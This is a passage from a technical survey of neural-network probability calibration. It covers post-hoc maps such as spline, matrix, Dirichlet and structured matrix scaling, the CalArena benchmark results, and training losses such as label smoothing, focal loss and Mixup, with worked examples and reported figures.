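$$g(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ln p \,-\, b\ln(1-p) \,+\, c)}}$$

With $a = b$ this is Platt scaling on the logits, and with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Different values of $a$ and $b$ let the curve bend differently near 0 and near 1. Either map can move a probability across 0.5 and so change the predicted class.

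A spline is more flexible. It consists of cubic curves joined smoothly at points called knots. Lucena (2018), in *Spline-Based Probability Calibration*, fits a spline $S$ directly to the calibration data by minimizing

$$\text{loss}(S) + \lambda \int S''(x)^2\,dx$$

The second term penalizes curvature. A large $\lambda$ forces the spline towards a straight line, and a small one lets it follow every fluctuation in the data, so the effective number of parameters depends on $\lambda$. With more than two classes, the method can change the predicted class. Lucena reports that this improved accuracy on several problems by resolving uncertain cases better.

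*Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) fits a running total instead. The calibration cases are sorted by confidence, and $h(t)$ is the share of all cases that are both among the lowest fraction $t$ and correctly classified. The slope of $h$ at any point is the accuracy at that confidence. If $h(0.80) = 0.58$ and $h(0.85) = 0.62$, the 5% of cases in between contributed 4 percentage points of correct predictions, so their accuracy is 0.04/0.05 = 0.80. The running total is smoother than the individual 0-or-1 outcomes, so a spline with a few knots can be fitted to it by ordinary least squares. Applied to the top class alone, the method changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

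### Maps that take all the classes together

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling also lets each class's new logit depend on the logits of all the others:

$$\text{vector: } \operatorname{softmax}(a_k z_k + b_k) \qquad\qquad \text{matrix: } \operatorname{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

Vector scaling can correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs, or one that predicts dogs too rarely. If an image has logits of 2.0 for cat and 1.8 for dog, adding an offset of 0.3 to the dog logit changes the prediction from cat to dog.

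Matrix scaling can also correct confusions between particular classes. In the earlier example of overlapping classes A and B, the best temperature gave a log loss of 2.99. If $W$ has ones on the diagonal and in the two entries that link A and B, both classes get A's logit of 10 and a probability of 0.499. The log loss falls to 0.70, close to the ideal 0.69.

Dirichlet calibration, which Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, proposed, arrives at nearly the same map from an assumption about the network's outputs. Suppose that the probability vectors $q$ for cases of class $j$ follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over probability vectors. Its density is proportional to $\prod_i q_i^{\alpha_{ji}-1}$. If $\pi_j$ is the frequency of class $j$, Bayes' rule gives

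$$P(Y=j \mid q) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_j}{B(\alpha_j)} \prod_i q_i^{\alpha_{ji}-1}$$

where $B(\alpha_j)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The logarithm of the right-hand side is linear in the values $\ln q_i$, so the map is $\operatorname{softmax}(W \ln q + b)$. This is matrix scaling applied to log-probabilities instead of logits. For two classes it reduces to beta calibration, and with $W = I/T$ and $b = 0$ it is temperature scaling. As with Platt scaling, the method can work even if the assumption behind it is false.

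Kull and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A test of top-class calibration did not reject calibration at the 1% level ($p = 0.017$), but a classwise test did ($p < 0.0001$), because the network overestimated the probability of one class and underestimated that of another. They also fitted a correction matrix for a network that reads house numbers. One entry of the matrix raised the probability of a 2 whenever the network assigned a high probability to an 8. The corrected network misclassified 26 fewer 2s as 8s.

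Ensemble temperature scaling takes a much smaller step beyond one temperature. It mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with a uniform guess:

$$g(p)_k = w_1\,p_k(T) + w_2\,p_k + w_3\,\frac{1}{K}$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the method has three free parameters for any number of classes $K$ and does not change the predicted class. The uniform component helps with errors made at very high confidence. With a logit gap of 20 between two classes, a temperature of 2 still leaves a confidence of 0.99995. With many classes, a uniform weight of $w_3 = 0.02$ caps the confidence at about 0.98.

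### Counting parameters

| Map | Numbers fitted for $K$ classes | For 1,000 classes | Can change the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | no |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | 3 | no |
| Vector scaling | $2K$ | 2,000 | yes |
| Histogram binning, one-versus-rest, ten bins | $10K$ | 10,000 | yes |
| Isotonic regression or smoothing spline, one-versus-rest | depends on the data | – | yes |
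| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | $K(K+1)$ | 1,001,000 | yes |

For ImageNet, Guo and colleagues had 25,000 calibration images, and matrix scaling had about 40 parameters per image. The fit didn't converge. On CIFAR-100, they fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images, and matrix scaling raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255 and its error rate from 28% to 39%. Vector scaling, with 200 parameters, lowered the ECE to 0.013. A map with too many parameters can overfit, which means it fits accidents of the calibration set that don't recur in new data. Guo and colleagues concluded that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with regularization (a penalty on large parameter values).

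Kull and colleagues disputed this. They left the diagonal of $W$ free and penalized the off-diagonal entries and the offsets:

$$\frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}^2 + \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_j b_j^2$$

They chose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the calibration set and checking on the rest. Across 14 networks, matrix scaling with this penalty had the best average rank on log loss, 1.64, against 3.5 for temperature scaling. Setting the off-diagonal entries, which link different classes, to zero afterwards made almost no difference for six of the networks and made the other eight worse.

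### Structured matrix scaling

Berta and colleagues designed structured matrix scaling to work without this tuning. It applies temperature scaling first, to bring the logits of different networks to a common scale. It then fits

$$\operatorname{softmax}\bigl((I + \operatorname{diag}(v) + M)\,z + b\bigr)$$

where $v$ adjusts each class's multiplier, $M$ contains only off-diagonal entries and $b$ contains the offsets. With $n$ calibration cases, the default penalty is

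$$\frac{K}{n}\|b\|^2 + \frac{K}{n}\|v\|^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\|M\|^2$$

If all three groups of parameters are zero, only the temperature remains. With few calibration cases, heavy penalties keep the map close to temperature scaling. The penalties fade as $n$ grows, losing their effect on the multipliers and offsets before the links between classes. For 5,000 cases, the penalty weight on $M$ is 0.018 with ten classes and 1.98 with a hundred.

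By contrast, the penalty of Kull and colleagues puts less weight on each squared entry as the number of classes grows, because it divides by the number of off-diagonal entries. With a hundred classes and $\lambda = 0.001$, that weight is about one ten-millionth. Berta and colleagues searched for good settings on 33 datasets and found that penalties growing with the number of parameters generally worked better. But on 32 other datasets, their tuned settings did no better than setting every constant to one, so they kept the simple version.

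The next table shows the change in log loss on CIFAR-100 for two networks whose outputs Kull and colleagues published. Negative values are improvements.

| Correction | 110-layer ResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.602 | −0.134 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.598 | −0.266 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +35.361 | +8.204 |
| Dirichlet calibration, fixed penalty | +0.400 | +0.166 |
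| Structured matrix scaling | −0.608 | −0.273 |

The structured penalty clearly prevents the severe failure in the third row. Its gain over temperature scaling is large for LeNet but tiny for the ResNet, where there was little left to correct. The Dirichlet row understates that method's performance because Berta and colleagues fixed the penalty at a default value to save time. With tuned penalties, Kull and colleagues had lowered the same ResNet's log loss by 0.598.

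Structured matrix scaling also did best on 1,365 experiments with tabular data. It lowered the log loss by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.015 for temperature scaling, and ran about 70 times as fast as Dirichlet calibration. A full matrix for ImageNet's 1,000 classes was too large to fit, so the ImageNet experiments used structured vector scaling, the version without $M$.

### Why a post-hoc map cannot add refinement

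A short proof shows why a post-hoc map $g$ of a network $f$ cannot lower the refinement error, the loss left after the best possible remapping, however many parameters it has. Any further remapping $h$ of the corrected outputs gives $h(g(f(x)))$, and this is also a remapping of the original outputs. Starting from the corrected outputs therefore offers no options that were missing before:

$$\text{Refinement}(g \circ f) = \min_h L(h \circ g \circ f) \;\ge\; \min_h L(h \circ f) = \text{Refinement}(f)$$

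The two sides are equal if $g$ never gives two different outputs the same value, because $g$ is then invertible. Binning breaks this condition because it gives all outputs in a bin the same value. In the earlier example with 1,000 predictions, the refinement part of the Brier score was 0.147. If one bin covers the groups at 0.95 and 0.75, all 900 of those predictions get a confidence of 0.817. The ECE is 0, but the refinement part rises to 0.160, and no later correction can separate the two groups.

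A post-hoc map can still raise accuracy. If a network systematically assigns too little probability to dogs, it sometimes ranks the wrong class highest even though its outputs, taken together, indicate a dog. Adding an offset to the dog score corrects the predicted class without using any new information about the input.

### Comparing the maps on a large scale

The inequality also gives a fair way to compare corrections, which Berta and colleagues use in *CalArena*. They measure how much a correction lowers the average loss on test data:

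$$\Phi(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_i), y_i\bigr) - \ell\bigl(g(f(x_i)), y_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The map can't improve refinement, so any gain must come from better calibration, and any refinement it destroys counts against it. They prefer the Brier score to log loss for $\ell$ because a single confident mistake can make log loss infinite. The measure covers the whole probability vector, so a method designed only for the top class might rank higher under a different measure.

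The benchmark has 1,791 experiments in seven parts, and each experiment uses one model on one dataset. A method's win rate is the share of other methods it beats, averaged over the experiments. The uncorrected model counts as one of the methods.

| Part | Experiments | Leading methods | Best win rate | Uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models, two classes | 832 | spline, quadratic, beta | about 0.6 | about 0.5 |
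| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | spline, quadratic, beta | above 0.7 | below 0.5 |
| Vision, two classes | 13 | Platt scaling on logits | above 0.8 | below 0.2 |
| Classical tabular models, several classes | 520 | structured matrix scaling | nearly 0.7 | below 0.5 |
| Newer tabular models, several classes | 84 | spline, structured matrix, vector | – | – |
| Vision, several classes | 20 | structured matrix scaling | nearly 0.95 | below 0.2 |
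| ImageNet | 8 | ensemble temperature scaling | nearly 1.0 | – |

Corrections helped the vision networks far more than the tabular models. Structured matrix scaling lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.052 in the 20 multiclass vision experiments, but by 0.0002 for the newer tabular models on multiclass tasks. Only 41 of the experiments involve images, so there is the least evidence for the largest effect. None involve language models, whose next-word predictions have so many classes that few of these maps would be usable.

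The most successful maps are smooth and either have few parameters or use a penalty suited to the problem. Structured matrix scaling has as many parameters as plain matrix scaling, but the plain version worsened the Brier score by 0.101 in the 20 vision experiments. Dirichlet calibration improved it by only 0.001, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling. However, all methods ran with fixed settings, and Dirichlet calibration is among those most likely to gain from tuning. General-purpose decision-tree learners mostly did worse than the dedicated methods. One of them improved when Berta and colleagues made its trees shallower and required its output to rise with the original probability.

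Smoothness also explains part of the gap between isotonic regression, which fits a step function, and its centred variant. On the classical two-class tabular models, the centred variant lowered the Brier score by 0.0030 and isotonic regression lowered it by 0.0023. In the 13 two-class vision experiments, however, isotonic regression lowered the score more, by 0.030 against 0.026.

Binning is the clearest example of why ECE is a poor way to judge these methods. For classical models on two-class tabular data, equal-count binning improved ECE the most of the 20 entries but had the worst Brier score. In Guo and colleagues' 2017 results for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, binning lowered ECE from 0.055 to 0.044 but raised the error rate from 22% to 48%.

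The ImageNet part of *CalArena* gives an even more extreme case. Positive numbers in the table are improvements.

| Correction | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble temperature scaling | +0.004 | +0.038 | 0 |
| Structured vector scaling | +0.003 | +0.032 | 0.0 |
| Temperature scaling | +0.003 | +0.032 | 0 |
| Platt scaling, one-versus-rest | +0.001 | +0.029 | −0.2 |
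| Vector scaling | 0.000 | +0.027 | −0.1 |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | −0.015 | +0.008 | −1.0 |
| Binning with equal counts, one-versus-rest | −0.651 | +0.028 | −73.7 |

The last row results from using equally filled bins. For each class, the top one of ten bins holds a tenth of all images, but only one image in a thousand belongs to the class. Even if all of these land in the top bin, they make up only about 1% of it. No class can therefore get a probability much above 0.01, and each image has about 100 classes near that value. The predicted class is almost arbitrary, so accuracy is as low as confidence, which makes ECE low.

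One-versus-rest methods have a milder form of this problem, because each class's map is fitted to very few positive cases and the rescaling then disturbs the result. On datasets with three classes, one-versus-rest splines beat structured matrix scaling more often than not, but their advantage disappears as datasets with four, five and six classes are added. On ImageNet, every one-versus-rest method except Platt scaling made the Brier score worse, and Platt scaling, with 2,000 parameters, still did worse than a single temperature. Ensemble temperature scaling, with three parameters, had the best Brier score there, but it lowered log loss by 0.026, while plain temperature scaling lowered it by 0.040.

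## Training losses that soften targets or reward less certainty

Changing the training loss can keep a classifier from becoming overconfident, whereas a post-hoc map reduces overconfidence after training.

### Why cross-entropy training leads to overconfidence

For an example with true class $y$, cross-entropy can be written in terms of the differences between logits:

$$L = -\ln p_y = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

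If the network classifies the example correctly, every difference $z_y - z_j$ is positive. Multiplying all the logits by a number $s$ then changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = -\sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,(z_y - z_j)$$

which is negative at every $s$. The loss keeps falling as the logits grow and reaches zero only in the limit of infinite logits. This supports the explanation that Guo and colleagues suggested in 2017: a network with no training errors left can keep lowering its loss just by enlarging its last layer's weights.

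The same growth is harmful on new data. Suppose a two-class network classifies every training example correctly but only 90% of new ones, and the gap between its two logits is always the same.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The loss on new data is lowest at a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where the confidence is 0.90. The training loss has no such minimum, so it does not stop the gap from growing past this value.

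In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and found that the average test loss and the ECE both rose after epoch 150. The whole rise in loss came from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. Stopping early did not fully solve the problem, because the intermediate network with the lowest validation ECE was better calibrated than the final one but had a much higher test error.

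In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100. Their network was underconfident at the start of training, but its confidence kept rising after accuracy levelled off. They attribute this to the training labels, which put all the probability on one class.

### What margins and curvature add

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, describe this growth through the margin, $m = z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j$, which is positive when the prediction is right. Each wrong class has at most $e^{-m}$ times the probability of the true class, so the $K-1$ wrong classes together have a probability of at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$. If $Q$ is the average of $e^{-m}$ over a dataset, it follows that

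$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q$$

When every example is correctly classified, the ECE is also at least $Q/K$. If small changes in the weights have a bounded effect on the logits, the same $Q$ limits the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights.

A network that has fitted its whole training set has a training accuracy of 1, so its training ECE is the average gap between its confidence and 1. Larger margins raise the network's confidence, which shrinks that gap but also makes the network overconfident on new data, so calibration can improve on training data while getting worse on test data. The bound is not useful for test data because misclassified examples have negative margins, which can push it far above 1, the maximum possible ECE. For example, if 10% of the examples in a ten-class problem have a margin of −3, the bound is above 18.

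Morosini and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with five optimizers and tracked calibration and curvature throughout training. On the training data, the average correlation between the two ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 across optimizers. On test data, it was at least 0.96 for three optimizers, but 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon. Muon, which evens out the size of updates in different directions, produced very large training margins and almost no training ECE, but the network was badly overconfident on test images.

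They then proposed a loss, CalMO, that penalizes fragile margins:

$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + \lambda_r\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\bigr) + \lambda_s\,\|\nabla_x m\|^2$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $x'$ is a slightly altered copy of the image $x$, chosen to maximize the loss. The second term keeps the outputs for the two images similar. The third penalizes a margin that changes quickly as the image changes.

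With a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CalMO lowered test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 under Muon and from 0.081 to 0.056 under stochastic gradient descent. Under SAM, an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss, the change from 0.020 to 0.017 was within the variation between runs. Plain cross-entropy with SAM was about as well calibrated as CalMO with Muon and more accurate (85.0% against 81.7%), so the choice of optimizer mattered about as much as the new loss. All of these networks were far less accurate than those of Mukhoti and colleagues, which classified about 95% of the same test images correctly.

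### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives the correct logit a finite best value. It replaces each hard label with a mixture of that label and the uniform distribution:

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

With hard labels, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the true-class logit is $p_y - 1$, which is always negative, so training always raises that logit. With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient is zero when the probabilities equal these targets, which puts the true-class logit $\ln(0.91/0.01) = \ln 91$, or about 4.5, above each of the others. If the confidence in the true class reaches 0.99, the gradient is +0.08 and training lowers the logit.

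With label smoothing of strength $\alpha$ over $K$ classes, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by $\ln(1 + K(1-\alpha)/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this gap is 9.1 with 1,000 classes and 13.7 with 100,000. The optimal confidence stays near 0.90, but reaching it takes a larger gap when there are more wrong classes.

The smoothed loss is also a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution $u$:

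$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + \text{constant}$$

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) showed that label smoothing makes the last hidden layer's activations for each class form a tight cluster. A logit measures how close these activations are to a template for the class. All wrong classes have the same target, so smoothing pulls each training example close to the template for its class and to an equal distance from all the others. With hard labels, the clusters are broader and retain information about how similar a particular image of a poodle is to a tench (a fish). Smoothing largely erases that information.

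The loss of information matters in distillation, where a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. In one test with handwritten digits, a large network trained with hard labels had an error of 0.67%, and the small network that learned from it had 0.74%. Training the large network with smoothed labels lowered its error to 0.59% but raised the small network's to 0.91%.

### The entropy penalty

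Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, leave the labels as they are and subtract a multiple of the output's entropy $H(p)$ from the loss:

$$L = -\ln p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k + \beta p_k\bigl(\ln p_k + H(p)\bigr)$$

Since $H(p) = \ln K - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$, rewarding high entropy amounts to using the label smoothing penalty with the divergence reversed. As any class's probability approaches zero, $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ grows without limit, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ never exceeds $\ln K$.

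The entropy penalty also gives a finite logit gap $d$. If the label is always the same and the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$p_y\,d = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the best gap is about 10 and the confidence is 0.9996. A penalty weight of 0.1 is therefore much milder than a smoothing parameter of 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the gap shrinks to 2.1 and the confidence to 0.48. A variant applies the penalty only when the entropy falls below a threshold, so it acts mainly near the end of training.

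Pereyra and colleagues measured error rates and similar task scores but not calibration. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the error from 7.04% to 6.77%, and label smoothing lowered it to 6.89%. The best penalty weight $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 for CIFAR-10 to 2.5 for translation, so a value chosen for one task may be quite wrong for another. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that combining the two methods gave the best-calibrated probabilities under dataset shift when no post-hoc correction was applied.

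### Focal loss

Focal loss dates from 2017, when it was introduced for detecting objects in images. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability of the true class rises:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^\gamma \ln p_y$$

An exponent of $\gamma = 0$ gives cross-entropy. For other values, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$g(p_y) = (1-p_y)^\gamma - \gamma\,p_y(1-p_y)^{\gamma-1}\ln p_y$$

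With $\gamma = 3$ this factor is 1.29 at $p_y = 0.1$, about 1 at 0.25, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Hard examples therefore have slightly more influence than under cross-entropy, and examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence have almost none. This leaves little to keep the last layer's weights growing. Mukhoti and colleagues found that these weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but became smaller between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

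When an input always has the same label, focal loss has its minimum at a probability of 1, whereas label smoothing has its minimum at a finite gap between logits. Training with focal loss approaches this probability very slowly. If the exponent $\gamma$ is too large, training slows down too early. At $\gamma = 7$, the gradient is only 0.05 times that of cross-entropy when $p_y = 0.5$, so training can stall while the network's predictions are still uncertain.

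Mukhoti and colleagues also link focal loss to the entropy penalty. For $\gamma \ge 1$, $(1-p_y)^\gamma$ is at least $1-\gamma p_y$, and so

$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma\ln p_y \;\ge\; -\ln p_y + \gamma\,p_y\ln p_y \;\ge\; -\ln p_y - \gamma H(p)$$

Focal loss is never smaller than cross-entropy minus $\gamma$ times the entropy of the predicted distribution. This suggests that training with either loss has a similar effect, but doesn't prove it, because lowering an upper bound need not lower the quantity it bounds.

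### Mixup

Mixup changes the inputs as well as the labels. It draws two training examples and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains on the blend:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy against the blended label, so its gradient with respect to logit $k$ at $\tilde x$ is $p_k - \tilde y_k$. If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog, the targets are 0.7 and 0.3, and the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution. A small $\alpha$ mostly gives blends dominated by one image, and a large $\alpha$ gives blends close to half and half.

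Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether Mixup's blended images or its soft labels improve calibration. They blended images as usual but gave each blend the hard label of the nearer class. Calibration did not improve as it did with full Mixup, so the soft labels are essential to the improvement. On ImageNet, Mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing for one network but not for another.

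Calibration was best with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Higher values made the networks underconfident. One reason is that a blend can coincide with a real example of another class. If class C lies halfway between A and B, an even blend of A and B looks like C but is labeled "half A, half B", so training on it lowers the network's confidence in correct predictions of C.

Later work confirms that Mixup is sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence falls rapidly as $\alpha$ grows, and *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that stronger mixing can substantially raise calibration error on corrupted images. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) describes the choice of $\alpha$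 as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

### Biased even at their optimum

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit the network would output the true probabilities. The other losses generally lack this property. With label smoothing of strength $\alpha$ over $K$ classes, the best output for class $k$ is $(1-\alpha)\pi_k + \alpha/K$, where $\pi_k$ is the true probability of that class. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, a true probability of 0.80 gives an output of $0.9 \times 0.80 + 0.01 = 0.73$.

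For focal loss, averaging the gradient over the true class probabilities and setting it to zero shows that $\pi_k$ is proportional to $p_k/g(p_k)$:

$$\pi_k = \frac{p_k/g(p_k)}{\sum_j p_j/g(p_j)}$$

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved this formula and showed that the map never changes the predicted class. With two classes, $\gamma = 2$ and an output of 0.80 for the first class, the factor $g$ is 0.111 at 0.80 and 1.155 at 0.20. Dividing each output by its factor gives 7.18 and 0.173, so the true probability of the first class is $7.18/(7.18 + 0.173) = 0.976$.

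The next table compares the losses at their optimum. The middle column is for inputs that always have the same label, and the last is for inputs that have the more common label 80% of the time.

| Loss | Best logit gap, ten classes | Output when the truth is 0.80, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | infinite | 0.80 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 4.5 | 0.77 |
| Entropy penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 10.0 | 0.78 |
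| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | infinite | 0.63 |

Focal loss usually biases a classifier towards underconfidence, and always does so when the confidence is above 0.5. With many classes, it can also cause overconfidence. For example, if there are 1,000 classes, $\gamma = 1$, and the classifier outputs 0.10 for one class and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the true probability of that class is 0.090.

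### Why a biased loss can still help

A real network doesn't reach this optimum. Cross-entropy makes it overconfident on new data, and a loss that favours underconfidence can offset that. Suppose a ten-class network trained with a smoothing parameter of 0.1 has a confidence of 0.91 on most inputs. If it gets 91% of new cases right, it is calibrated. At an accuracy of 85% it is still overconfident, though less so than if its confidence had risen towards 1, and at 98% it is underconfident. The smoothing parameter doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel only if someone tunes the parameter or happens to pick a good value.

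For focal loss, Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, made the cancellation more precise. They proved that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after a fixed map that raises the confidence. For two classes this map is almost the same as temperature scaling with

$$\frac{1}{T} \approx 0.95\,\gamma + 0.85$$

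The loss's built-in map raises the network's probabilities. Training fits these raised probabilities to the training data, but the network outputs the lower ones from before the map. Networks trained with cross-entropy often need a temperature of about 2 to 2.5 on new data. With several classes and common exponents, the map resembles a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5. The two temperatures multiply to about 1, so the network's outputs need little further correction. This assumes that the gap between training and test data is the same whichever loss is used.

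Their measurements fit this account. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the temperature that minimized log loss was 1.59 after cross-entropy training, 1.05 with $\gamma = 1$, 0.75 with $\gamma = 3$ and 0.49 with $\gamma = 7$. The network thus went from overconfident to clearly underconfident as the exponent rose. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1% over the same range.

If the cancellation account is right, networks that overfit more should need a larger focal-loss exponent, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that they do. On CIFAR-10, the best exponent was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers. It rose to 3 when the 110-layer network had only a tenth of the training data. On most of 30 further datasets, focal loss gave worse calibration than cross-entropy. Their exact formula for recovering the true probabilities helped on a large set of house-number images but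 made ECE worse on CIFAR-10, where the networks were too far from the optimum for it to apply.

### The experiments of 2019 and 2020, and later doubts

Müller and colleagues reported the first large calibration results for label smoothing, comparing it with temperature scaling of a network trained on hard labels.

| Data and network | ECE, hard labels | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
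|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 56-layer ResNet | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error but never did better than temperature scaling with a single temperature. In translation, it improved the quality score, but its log loss was worse than with hard labels at every temperature tested, which ECE alone would not have shown.

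A year later, Mukhoti and colleagues compared more losses on 11 combinations of data and network. Their label smoothing is slightly different because it spreads $\alpha = 0.05$ over the wrong classes only. Their preferred focal loss uses $\gamma = 5$ when the true class has a probability below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise. The table gives ECE before any post-hoc correction for five of the 11 combinations.

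| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Label smoothing | Focal, $\gamma = 3$ | Focal, $\gamma = 5$ or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 50-layer ResNet | 0.175 | 0.065 | 0.078 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50-layer ResNet | 0.153 | 0.044 | 0.152 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| 20 News (articles) | 0.179 | 0.136 | 0.048 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
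| Film-review sentences, Tree-LSTM | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.161 | 0.092 |

One of the two focal versions had the lowest ECE in seven of the 11 cases, all with images. Label smoothing was best on both text datasets. The failures in the table look like overcorrection. On Tiny ImageNet, label smoothing turned an overconfident network into an equally underconfident one, moving the best temperature from 1.4 to 0.7, so the table seems to show no change. Focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ also left the film review network underconfident, with a best temperature of 0.5.

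Results for the Brier score, which is proper, show that calibration can improve without a biased loss. As a training loss, it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of the 11 cases and a lower ECE than label smoothing in eight. For two classes, its gradient is $4p_y(1-p_y)$ times that of cross-entropy, a factor of 0.04 at $p_y = 0.99$. Like focal loss, it largely stops raising the confidence of examples that are already classified correctly. It sometimes reduced accuracy, though, and on Tiny ImageNet the error rose from 49.8% to 53.2%.

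Researchers have since questioned the usual explanation of why focal loss improves calibration, which is that it directs training towards hard examples. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) notes that inverse focal loss has also been credited with better calibration, although it gives more weight to confident examples. If both findings hold, emphasis on hard examples can't be the whole reason. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* that focal loss doesn't scale an example's gradient in line with its uncertainty, and that one class's output isn't enough to judge that uncertainty. They instead weight the gradient by the example's Brier score, which uses the outputs for all classes.

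The benefit of these losses is also uneven in newer tests. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025), focal loss gave worse calibration than an uncorrected network on one version of CIFAR-100, and its effect depended heavily on the architecture. A fixed amount of softening can't suit every example, so *FedLAS* adjusts label smoothing during training to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. The adjustment is based on the size of the network's internal features, which must be a reliable sign of confidence for the method to work.

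Overconfidence has also become a concern in language models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them more overconfident in every language tested, including languages unlikely to occur in the training examples. That paper and *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) both use label smoothing to reduce overconfidence.

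### How label smoothing harms the ranking of errors

Lower average confidence doesn't help a user who wants to know which predictions to distrust. In selective classification, the system withholds its least confident predictions, so only their ranking by confidence matters. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing makes this ranking worse, and more so as the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ grows. They tested image classification on ImageNet and pixel labelling of street scenes, with convolutional networks and a transformer. When they allowed an error rate of 1% among accepted ImageNet predictions, the networks trained with smoothing could accept almost none.

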